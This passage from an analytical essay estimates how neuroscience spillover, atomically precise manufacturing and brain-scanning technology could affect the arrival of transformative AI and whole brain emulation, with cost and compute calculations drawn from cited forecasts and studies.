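Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a similar workshop two years earlier, in which the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer entrance to general AI. The two results sound quite different but are compatible, because having emulations may be good even if trying to get them is dangerous. Similarly, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that emulation would probably reduce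 the risk from the first transition to machine intelligence. But an attempt to build it might produce brain-inspired AI instead, and a second transition to ordinary AI might follow.

Readers questioned the reasoning behind the estimate as soon as the report came out. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one reader agreed that researchers would be able to emulate neurons before whole brains, but argued that getting from neurons to brain-inspired AI might be about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler subsystems first. The reply seems right about the order of events, but it gives no reason to expect brain-inspired AI soon.

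The number deserves little weight. It came from informal guesses by people in a small field, and by the report's own account there were "many shortcomings" in how the organisers collected them. It compares brain-inspired AI only with emulation, so it doesn't measure how likely either is to beat AI built from scratch. It also depends heavily on what counts as brain-inspired. Bostrom's definition covers any AI that uses elements from biology without implementing them fully realistically. Today's neural networks arguably meet that definition, in which case brain-inspired AI is already far ahead of emulation. If the term requires some new discovery about the brain, there is no sign yet that such an AI is close.

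### What AI has borrowed from neuroscience so far

In the memo on emulation, djbinder sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience, and only two drew on it heavily. One is the idea of a neural network itself, which djbinder dates to 1958. The other is the convolutional network of 1989, in which each unit responds to a small patch of an image, much as cells in the visual cortex do. Even this network departs from biology, because it applies the same connection strengths at every position in the image, and separate synapses in a brain cannot share a strength.

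Another five innovations have a weak connection, including attention, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. The most instructive is temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions of reward by comparing successive ones. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, drawing on mathematics and the psychology of animal behaviour. Almost a decade later, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons behave much as the algorithm would predict. djbinder also cites the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, who argued in 2024 that in most of the standard examples, ideas had flowed mainly from AI to neuroscience.

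The remaining 13 innovations have no meaningful debt. They include backpropagation (the standard way of training neural networks), the transformer design behind today's language models, and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training. None of the innovations since 2011 has a strong debt.

Counting innovations this way undervalues the early ideas borrowed from neuroscience. Almost everything else on the list is an improvement to neural networks, so the idea of the network is surely worth more than one-twentieth of the total. But AI developers already have that idea, and the question here is what further neuroscience research would add.

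Recent work has not changed this assessment much. Neuroscientists and AI researchers at an August 2025 workshop described their fields as only loosely connected. They saw room for closer work on robotics, language, learning and brain-inspired hardware, and argued for a deliberate programme of "NeuroAI". AI also continues to help neuroscience. In 2024, two teams used machine learning to set unknown parameters in models of the fly's brain.

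Some investors expect a much larger contribution and are funding the work directly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum contributor, the company Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to gather brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The funding is not evidence that the algorithm is close to being discovered.

The contributor attributes the thin record to neuroscience being hard and not having got very far, which has left little for AI developers to use. This is plausible, and it means that a poor record does not rule out a large spillover later. It also means that the spillover would come mostly from a much more advanced neuroscience than today's.

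### Why $100 million might buy one day

djbinder tried to put a number on the spillover by asking how much sooner AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. The calculation, from one of the appendices that Claude mostly wrote, multiplies two fractions:

days gained = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ a year's spending on relevant neuroscience)

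djbinder uses 3% as neuroscience's share of AI progress, but thinks the single most likely value is zero. The list of innovations suggests up to 20% on a generous reading of the whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Spending also suggests a low figure. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and perhaps $2–4 billion on neuroscience that bears on computation. If neuroscience contributed far more than its share of the money, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it. The spending argument is fairly weak, because a company that pays for basic research often cannot stop its competitors from using the results.

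For the other fraction, djbinder puts the cost of relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million would fund about 7% of a year's work. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days.

The formula does not depend on how long advanced AI takes to arrive. If it takes ten years rather than five, $100 million would be half as large a share of all the neuroscience done in that time, but neuroscience would have twice as much AI progress to contribute to, so the effects cancel.

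Changing the assumptions moves the answer by days rather than months:

| Assumption | Days gained |
|---|---|
| djbinder's central case | 0.8 |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $3 billion a year | 0.4 |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $0.5 billion a year | 2 |
| Neuroscience provides 10% of AI progress | 2.6 |
| Emulation research is ten times as useful to AI as other neuroscience, dollar for dollar | 8 |

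The memo is inconsistent about spending, and both alternative figures have some support in it. The $3 billion is the middle of the range that djbinder compares with AI spending, and the $0.5 billion comes from Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for all basic neuroscience. The last row matters most to the spillover argument. djbinder treats a dollar of emulation research as equivalent to any other dollar of relevant neuroscience, whereas the Effective Altruism Forum contributor thinks emulation research is unusually dangerous because it aims directly at the mechanisms that make people intelligent. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but even that gives a speed-up of little more than a week.

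An average speed-up of a few days can, however, reflect a small chance of a very large one. djbinder considers the possibility that deep learning stalls and neuroscience then supplies the missing idea. If such a discovery has a 20% chance of happening per decade and would bring AI forward by five years, neuroscience speeds up AI by an average of one year per decade, which gives the 10% in the table. $100 million pays for about 0.7% of a decade's research, so on these numbers it has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the discovery and bringing AI forward by five years, and otherwise has no effect.

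The formula also assumes that research starts to help AI as soon as somebody pays for it. A laboratory might need several years to build instruments, run experiments and turn the results into something an AI developer could use. If transformative AI is only a few years away, most of the results of the $100 million would come too late to matter, and even one day would be an overestimate.

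## How could atomically precise manufacturing bring transformative AI sooner?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could speed up AI by making chips much cheaper, even without any new understanding of how intelligence works. Developers train AI systems by trial and error on huge numbers of chips, so cheaper chips would let them train larger systems earlier. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin found it very plausible that advanced nanotechnology would bring transformative AI forward in this way, provided the nanotechnology came first. He also guessed, very tentatively, that better computers would come before new weapons and the technology's other dramatic effects. With so much computing power available, developers might also keep using today's training methods, presumably because they would have less need to invent better ones.

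### Drexler's mechanical computer

The physical argument starts from how machinery's performance changes with size. If engineers halve every dimension of a moving part and keep its speed the same, it has half as far to go, so it completes its motion twice as often. It also has an eighth of the volume and mass, so eight parts fit where one did before, and each motion takes an eighth of the energy. A given volume of machinery then does 16 times as many operations for only twice the power.

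Drexler applied this reasoning to a computer in *Nanosystems*, and Freitas (1999) summarised the design in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. It computes with sliding rods about a nanometre wide. Each rod carries knobs, and its position determines whether a rod crossing it can move. Enough of these crossings can carry out any logical operation that an electronic chip can. A processor with a million crossings would fit into a cube 400 nanometres on a side, do about a billion operations a second and use 60 billionths of a watt.

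A billion operations a second is slow for a modern chip. Freitas expected electronic devices to switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than mechanical ones, because electrons are so much lighter than atoms. The rods' advantages are their small size and low energy use. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it runs AI models, and draws about 700 watts. A million of Drexler's processors would in theory match that speed with 0.06 watts, or roughly 12,000 times less energy per operation, in a cube 0.04 millimetres on a side. The comparison favours the rods, because it leaves out memory and communication, and one step of a simple processor may do less work than one FLOP on an H100.

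Nobody has built this computer, and an APM industry might never build it. A mechanical design is easier to understand and model than most nanoscale electronics, which makes it useful for showing what physics permits, but real products would more likely be electronic. Snodin points out that chip makers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on making finer features, and that this path ends at or near atomic precision. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicted that molecular electronics would ultimately make computers a trillion times more capable than those of its day. Ordinary chip-making has since delivered a good part of that gain.

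### Heat and the thermodynamic limit

A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Freitas estimates that each of Drexler's gates loses 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, less than 1/200 of that. The gates can stay below the limit because a rod that slides out and back doesn't have to erase any information.

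The registers, which hold intermediate results, do erase bits. If each of the processor's 10,000 registers gives off the minimum heat for erasing one bit every cycle, together they give off 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per cycle, about half of the 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules the whole processor uses. Better rods could therefore save little more than half of the energy, and any larger saving would have to come from erasing fewer bits. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Ralph Merkle suggested that nearly reversible computing, which runs steps backwards instead of erasing their results, might cut the energy per instruction at least another hundredfold.

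Removing the heat is a more immediate problem. A cubic centimetre of Drexler's processors would give off about a million watts, and the design relies on coolant flowing through it at nearly the speed of sound. A kilogram would use 600 megawatts. Engineers would have to spread the processors thinly, and electricity would probably cost far more than the processors themselves.

### Why free chips would not be enough

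*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, puts the possible cost of molecular memory made by APM at $1 to $1,000 per kilogram, mostly for materials. This excludes development, distribution and legal costs. One kilogram might hold around 6 × 10²³ bits, enough for about 20 million emulated brains at djbinder's figure of 3.5 million gigabytes each.

At these prices the material in a chip costs almost nothing, but chips are only part of the cost of computing. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, attributes 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre to servers. If an APM factory supplied exact copies of today's servers for free, the owner would still pay the other 40%, and computing would become only 2.5 times cheaper.

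A thousandfold fall in price therefore requires chips that not only cost less to make but also do far more computation per watt, so that each calculation needs less electricity, cooling and building space. Drexler's processors would be efficient enough if anything like them is possible, a question later sections examine. Even then, buyers might not get the whole saving, because a company that owned the only APM factory could charge slightly less than ordinary chip makers and keep the difference.

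### Compute prices in Cotra's forecast

The best-known forecast in which the price of computing largely determines the date is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when somebody could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. Affordability arrives in the first year t for which

S(t) × P(t) ≥ R(t)

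Here S is the money a developer will spend on its largest training run, P is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) a dollar buys, and R is the number of FLOP the training requires. R falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms.

Cotra estimated R from several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". In the most influential ones, she assumed a model about ten times as large as the human brain and estimated how much practice it would need. Practice is expensive if each attempt at a task takes days or months of thinking. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that training such a model on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra expected cheaper hardware, better algorithms and training budgets of $1 trillion or more to make this training affordable eventually. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

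APM would enter this model through FLOP per dollar. Cotra's figures for 2025 are 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a largest training run of $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If APM suddenly made computing a thousand times cheaper, the same billion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, and Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so ordinary hardware progress would take 25 years to produce the same gain.

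A thousandfold price fall would also greatly narrow the gap in Karnofsky's example, where the cost of a million trillion dollars is a million times a $1 trillion budget. The cost would still be a thousand times the budget, and algorithms and other hardware improvements would have to close the remaining gap.

A fall of this size is physically possible. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity would run Drexler's processors for about 6 × 10²³ operations, more than a million times Cotra's 2025 figure. She capped hardware at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar for this century, so her model already allows for computers about as cheap as Drexler's design would be. Under her assumptions, the industry would reach prices this low in the late 2070s, and APM would matter by bringing them sooner.

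### Twenty-five years or three

Cheaper chips from APM would bring transformative AI forward by less than 25 years, because developers' budgets and algorithms would also improve during that time. If hardware, budgets and algorithms together multiply the effective computing available by a factor g each year, a one-off gain of a factor B brings transformative AI forward by log B ÷ log g years, so the gain saves less time when the other inputs improve faster.

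Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update with what happened. Both sets of assumptions were about right on hardware prices and spending. But Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual improvement was about 200%. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 as the date for artificial general intelligence.

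Another measure of recent progress is how quickly a fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is rather faster than Cotra assumed.

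| What is improving | Yearly factor | Years of progress in a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, as Cotra assumed | 1.32 | 25 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 17 |
| Effective computing, as Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Effective computing, on the newer figures | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13 | 2.7 |

The first and last rows measure different things. Cotra's hardware trend tracks the price of doing the same arithmetic. The benchmark trend tracks the price of using a trained model to reach a score that some AI has already reached, so it reflects smaller and better-trained models and competition between sellers as well as cheaper chips. Roodman and Bye found that this price falls 75-fold a year when an AI first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Cotra's date depends instead on how quickly the cost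 of training an unprecedented system is falling, which the benchmark trend doesn't measure. The row for effective computing on the newer figures is a better guide to that, and it gives nearly the same answer of just under three years.

Three years is still a big change for one invention, and the effect of APM could be larger if other sources of AI progress slow. Epoch AI reports that the cost of the largest training runs is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion run becomes a $1 trillion run in five and a half years, and few developers could spend much more. If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would equal about four and a half years of progress. If algorithmic progress also dropped to the 30% a year that Cotra expected, it would equal about ten.

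All these figures are based on the assumption that computing power is what limits AI progress. Karnofsky considered this one of the main reasons Cotra's model might be too optimistic. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way for a system to practise the important tasks an enormous number of times. Cheaper chips help with experiments, but they do not shorten a year-long drug trial that an AI scientist has to learn from.

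A thousandfold fall in the price of computing would help brain emulation more clearly. On djbinder's central estimate, it would cut the cost of running an emulation from $40,000 an hour to $40, well below the $200 an hour of a senior knowledge worker. Ordinary AI systems would also become cheaper, so emulations would still have trouble competing with them.

Cheap computing might also affect how fast AI improves once it approaches human level. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) worried that APM would speed up the "takeoff" from AI below human level to AI far above it, leaving people less time to train the system to behave well. They cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who for this reason wanted advanced AI to come early relative to nanotechnology. On this view, APM might shorten the transition even if it did little to start it sooner.

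### Packaging, memory and power in 2026

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even though the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. To use more computing power, a developer needs packaged chips, memory and enough electricity, usually through a connection to the grid. APM might help with each of these to different degrees.

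Packaging joins processors and memory chips into a single unit. A mature APM factory could in principle skip this step by building the processor and its memory as one object. An early factory that made only one component would still need the same packaging lines as other chipmakers, so it would not relieve a packaging shortage and might make it worse.

Memory looks like a better early product than processors. A memory chip consists mostly of one simple cell repeated billions of times, while a processor has far more varied parts. Memory circuits can also route around a few faulty cells. Freitas estimated that arrays of Drexler's register rods could store about 10 million bits in a cubic micrometre. More memory would especially help emulation, because memory is its main bottleneck.

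Energy efficiency is especially valuable where grid connections are hard to get. Chips that are ten times as efficient let a site do ten times as much computing with the same grid connection. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Drexler's processors could do the same amount of arithmetic on 90 kilowatts, about as much as 90 American homes use.

APM could also help by supplying more electricity. Umbrello and Baum describe proposals to make solar panels from abundant elements such as iron and sulphur, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also mentions better batteries. But cheaper electricity would save AI companies little money. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Running it for five years would cost $4.5 billion,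 so even free electricity would save at most about a tenth of the total cost. Snodin also doubts that solar power would become very cheap, because better panels would not reduce the cost of land and labour.

Solar panels and batteries beside the data centre could still save time, because the owner would not have to wait for a grid connection. The saving is limited, since companies already build gigawatt data centres in about two years. It also may not require APM. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) listed efficient solar power among the products already emerging from the nanotechnology of the time.

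### From the first products to working chips

The earliest APM products would probably be of little use to AI developers. Drexler and Pamlin expected APM to develop through a series of advances that build on existing research. A machine that can place a few thousand atoms correctly is still far from being able to build a processor with billions of parts.

One good reason to expect computers fairly early in this series is their value per gram. Foresight Institute noted that molecular electronics might at first be worth billions of dollars per gram, whereas structural materials usually sell for dollars per kilogram. A manufacturer could therefore sell electronics while its process was still slow and extremely expensive. It would also need little material, since the processors to match the largest data centre would weigh about 0.15 grams, excluding memory, wiring and cooling.

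Production could then grow very quickly if the machinery copied itself. At one doubling every three days, a microgram of machinery would become a kilogram in 90 days. Design and testing would take much longer. Engineers would need circuits suited to the new process, ways to find and tolerate misplaced atoms, connections to ordinary electronics, cooling, and software that runs well on the new hardware. Makers of conventional chips usually take several years to get a new processor from first design to volume production, even with tools and factories that already work.

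Even then, the price of computing would not drop at once. Epoch AI found that the performance AI companies got per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips grew to a majority of spending. The first APM chips would likewise be a small part of the supply. But data-centre owners could install them in existing buildings, which already have power and cooling, avoiding the two years it takes to build a new site.

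If all this took three years from the first useful APM product, ordinary progress at the recent rate would multiply effective computing about 1,200-fold in that time. The APM chips would then multiply it by another thousand, but they would arrive too late to affect the date of transformative AI if the ordinary gain had already been enough to produce it.

### Probes and scanners for the brain

APM might also supply better instruments for studying the brain. Snodin lists very high-resolution brain monitoring among the possible effects of advanced nanotechnology, and thinks it might enable either whole brain emulation or neuromorphic AI. Eth's case for developing emulation first depends on nanoscale probes for this kind of monitoring.

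Drexler's figures suggest that putting a probe on every neuron would be much more practical than putting one on every synapse. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose the probes could safely add a tenth of that, or 2 watts, as heat. Divided among probes on all 86 billion neurons, this would give each about 23 trillionths of a watt, enough for roughly 460,000 operations a second at the efficiency that Freitas gives. Divided among probes on all 170 trillion synapses, it would allow each only about 240 operations a second, and each would also have to use some of its power to send out data. Space is also a problem. If each synapse probe were a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on a side, together they would take up 170 cubic centimetres, more than a tenth of the brain's volume.

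Scanning dead tissue avoids the limits on heat and space that apply inside a living brain. Cheap manufacturing could provide thousands of microscopes, so laboratories could image many slices at once. This would help to map the brain's wiring but would not show how the neurons behaved while alive.

Either kind of instrument would take longer to affect AI than cheap chips would. Doctors would have to show that billions of probes in a living person did no harm. Researchers would then have to record for long enough to see the brain learn, and use the recordings to build a working model. Any company that could make billions of probes, each with its own tiny processor, could presumably make very cheap computers too. AI developers could start using those computers while the first probes were still in safety trials.

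## What would it take to scan a human brain and turn the scan into a working model?

An emulation combines a record of one person's brain with general rules for how neurons behave. The record covers whatever differs between people, such as which neurons connect and how strongly, and researchers would get it by scanning the brain after death. Most of the rules would have to come from experiments on other tissue. Laboratories can already image and partly trace pieces of brain of about a cubic millimetre, so scanning a human brain mainly means repeating that work more than a million times. The rules are less certain, because nobody knows exactly how neurons change as a person learns, or how much molecular detail a model must include.

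### Why the brain has to be in pieces

No existing instrument can map the synapses of a living human brain. MRI is far too coarse, as Eth pointed out, and microscopes that can pick out single cells reach only about a millimetre into living tissue. A complete map therefore requires a preserved brain, cut into pieces small enough for stains to soak in.

The scan has to be sharp enough to trace the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, which are about 50 nanometres wide. The gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, while *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows a few tens of nanometres. A scan of a whole human brain would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres, or 3.6 × 10²⁰ at 15.

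### Electron microscopes or expanded tissue

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the synapse-level connectomes so far. Technicians stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out, and usually cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. The fastest microscopes scan each section with 91 electron beams at once. They can capture 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes reduce the average to 100–200 million.

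One microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to scan a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes at that speed, or 38,000 at half the speed. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000.

In the 2026 memo on emulation, djbinder put the cost of such a scan at very roughly $100 billion. This may be too low. In 2023, the British research charity Wellcome published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome expected the imaging to cost $200–300 million. Multiplying that by 2,400 to scale up to a human brain gives $480–720 billion, though manufacturers would presumably charge less per microscope if they built them by the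 thousand.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Such a microscope cannot separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres. Technicians fill the tissue with a gel, then add water so that everything swells evenly. The gel is nearly identical to the absorbent in babies' nappies, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*. After 16-fold expansion in each dimension, points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. A whole human brain expanded this much would occupy about five cubic metres.

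A version of this method called LICONN, published in 2025, traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy, but took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on a standard microscope. Faster light microscopes collect voxels 56 times as quickly, but so far at too low a resolution to trace every neuron. The last row of the table assumes that engineers can combine their speed with LICONN's resolution.

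| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Microscopes for a ten-year scan | Price of one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 19,000 | $0.5–10 million |
| Expansion microscopy, as LICONN did it | 900,000 | 90,000 | A few hundred thousand dollars |
| Expansion microscopy with faster microscopes | 16,000 | 1,600 | $175,000–250,000 |

If the faster version works, a project could buy enough microscopes to finish in one year for about $4 billion, plus the cost of chemicals and staff. djbinder divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre and allows 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling for each, which is a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. But technicians usually expand sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so today's methods would produce 14 to 20 times as many pieces to handle. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a human brain,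 and laboratories still struggle to make different batches of tissue swell by the same amount.

Expansion microscopy can also show which proteins a synapse contains, and this advantage might matter more than its price. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. In expanded tissue, technicians can attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins, four to six at a time and up to about 20 over several rounds, to see which receptors a synapse has. Each round requires imaging the brain again, so five rounds would take about five times as long as one. Software might save some of this work. The LICONN researchers trained a program to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, and its predictions were accurate on samples it had not been trained on.

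X-ray microscopes could image thicker pieces of tissue at a resolution close to 30 nanometres, so the brain would need far less slicing. But they are less developed than the other methods and generally require time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists also want to use.

Scanning a human brain at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel would produce about 2.4 zettabytes of data, roughly 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons, which would leave about 19 exabytes. djbinder estimates that storing 10 exabytes would cost $2.4 billion a year in the commercial cloud, and much less on the project's own disks. Storage would be expensive, but it should not be a major obstacle for a project that can afford the microscopes.

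### Tracing 86 billion neurons

Software then has to align the images, follow each neuron from one image to the next, and find the synapses. Even rare mistakes matter, because neurons are so long. One millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. A program that averaged one random mistake per 50,000 images would still make at least one mistake in 63% of such stretches. Some mistakes split a neuron into pieces, so nobody knows which cell a branch belongs to. Others merge two neurons and create connections that the person never had.

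People correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. In one dataset from mouse cortex, about 1,500 finished cells had taken more than a million edits (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*). Wellcome estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take 100,000 person-years. According to Asimov Press, it would cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and the whole project could last up to 17 years.

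Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the same work would cost "upwards of $1 billion". Much of the difference is probably due to wages, since they assume that a project can hire proofreaders for $10 an hour. At that wage, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion. Even so, proofreading is by far the largest expense. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research group in California that develops brain-mapping tools, puts it at more than 95% of the total, although its own figures give 86–95%.

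At $100–300 per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion, which no project could afford. Better software could reduce this. In 2025, researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways to join neuron fragments, then uses a second model to identify, from a larger area, which of the resulting shapes could be real neurons. On high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex, it made proofreading up to 84 times as productive. If the same improvement held across whole brains, proofreading would cost $83–250 million for a mouse and $100–310 billion for a human.

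Progress since then suggests that software will do still more of the proofreading. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, and trained a single vision model on them. The model matched human accuracy on such decisions across several species. Proofreading a whole brain also involves finding the places that need a decision. If AI can do both, the cost of proofreading will depend mostly on the price of computing.

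*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, charts the full cost of a connectome falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion. Reaching it would require cheaper imaging as well as better proofreading, because by Wellcome's figures, electron microscope imaging of a mouse brain alone costs $3–4 per neuron.

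Protein barcodes are another way to reduce proofreading. In E11 Bio's method, PRISM, harmless viruses carry genes for 18 protein tags into the brain of a living animal. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and makes those proteins throughout its branches. After death, technicians expand the tissue and stain it for each tag in turn. If a section is missing, software can match the cut branches on either side by their tags. Park and colleagues tested this on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. With the barcodes, software traced neurons eight times as far before making a mistake as it did with a single fluorescent label, and it rejoined branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

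Eighteen tags allow about 262,000 combinations, or barcodes, so in a human brain more than 300,000 neurons would share each barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even with 25 tags, about 10 million neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to. That is only one neuron in 8,000, and researchers could often tell the matching neurons apart by their positions.

Getting the genes into every neuron is harder. Viruses injected into the bloodstream reach 5–20% of brain cells at best, and a person would need the treatment while alive, so it could not help with an already preserved brain. E11 Bio hopes to map a mouse brain for $100 million in five years, but Balwit reports that nobody yet knew how much labour the barcodes would save. For human brains, software like PATHFINDER looks more practical because it needs no genetic treatment.

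### How much detail the model needs

With the map finished, researchers would have to decide what to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail and estimate the computation for most of them with a simple product:

operations per second = number of parts × operations per update × updates per second

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
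|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in about 10,000 parts of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of about 100 small chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7 | Also about 1,000 proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
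| 10 | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The estimates differ so much because each is the product of three numbers, all of which rise between levels 3 and 10. The number of parts grows from 10¹³ connections to 10²⁵ molecules. Each update takes a thousand times as many operations, and the model needs 10¹⁵ updates a second instead of 100 because molecules move so quickly. Together, these increases raise the estimate by 28 orders of magnitude. The estimates are also rough, and the figure for level 4 appears to be an error, since its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹.

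Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some details from levels 8 and 9, which describe how proteins fit together and where they sit in the cell. Even between levels 4 and 6, the computing required varies ten-million-fold. The running costs discussed earlier are based on about 10¹⁹ operations a second, near the bottom of that range, partly because the model used divides each neuron into five parts instead of 10,000.

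Emulation is practical only if details below some level can be ignored. Engineers can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits, without simulating the currents in its wires, because small changes in the currents don't change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones soon becomes inaccurate.

It is unclear how much fine detail a working model of the brain would need. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes affect behavior. But by their less strict standard for emulation, a copy that occasionally made a different choice from the original could still be a good one. The details that matter are those whose omission would change a person's memories, abilities or character.

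### Modelling signals that last milliseconds

Researchers understand the brain's fastest signals best. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit that gradually loses its charge:

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + RI

V is the voltage across the membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. A computer can run this with as few as four operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which came from experiments on the giant axon of a squid, model sodium and potassium currents separately. They can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond, but they reproduce the shape of real nerve signals. Modellers can also divide a neuron into several compartments, each with its own voltage,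 so that its branches can respond differently.

All these equations contain quantities that someone has to measure or estimate for each neuron, such as the number of ion channels in its membrane. Recordings of the brain's ordinary activity are often not enough to determine these quantities. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, C fires just afterwards, and the connectome shows both A and B connecting to C. Either might be driving C, and more recordings of the same activity would not reveal which. An experimenter can find out by making A fire alone. Neuroscientists often do this in animals with optogenetics, giving neurons a light-sensitive protein and then using light to switch them on or off.

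Nobody could test 86 billion neurons in a living person this way, so the model's builders would have to infer most of the quantities from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can collect both kinds of data, then applying the results to larger brains. In mouse cortex, scientists measured the strength of synapses, imaged them with electron microscopes, and found that size reliably predicted strength. This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that a scan can supply everything else a model needs, or that rules learned in small animals such as fish will hold in people. Experiments on human neurons in a dish could test whether the rules hold.

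### Why a scan cannot show how the brain learns

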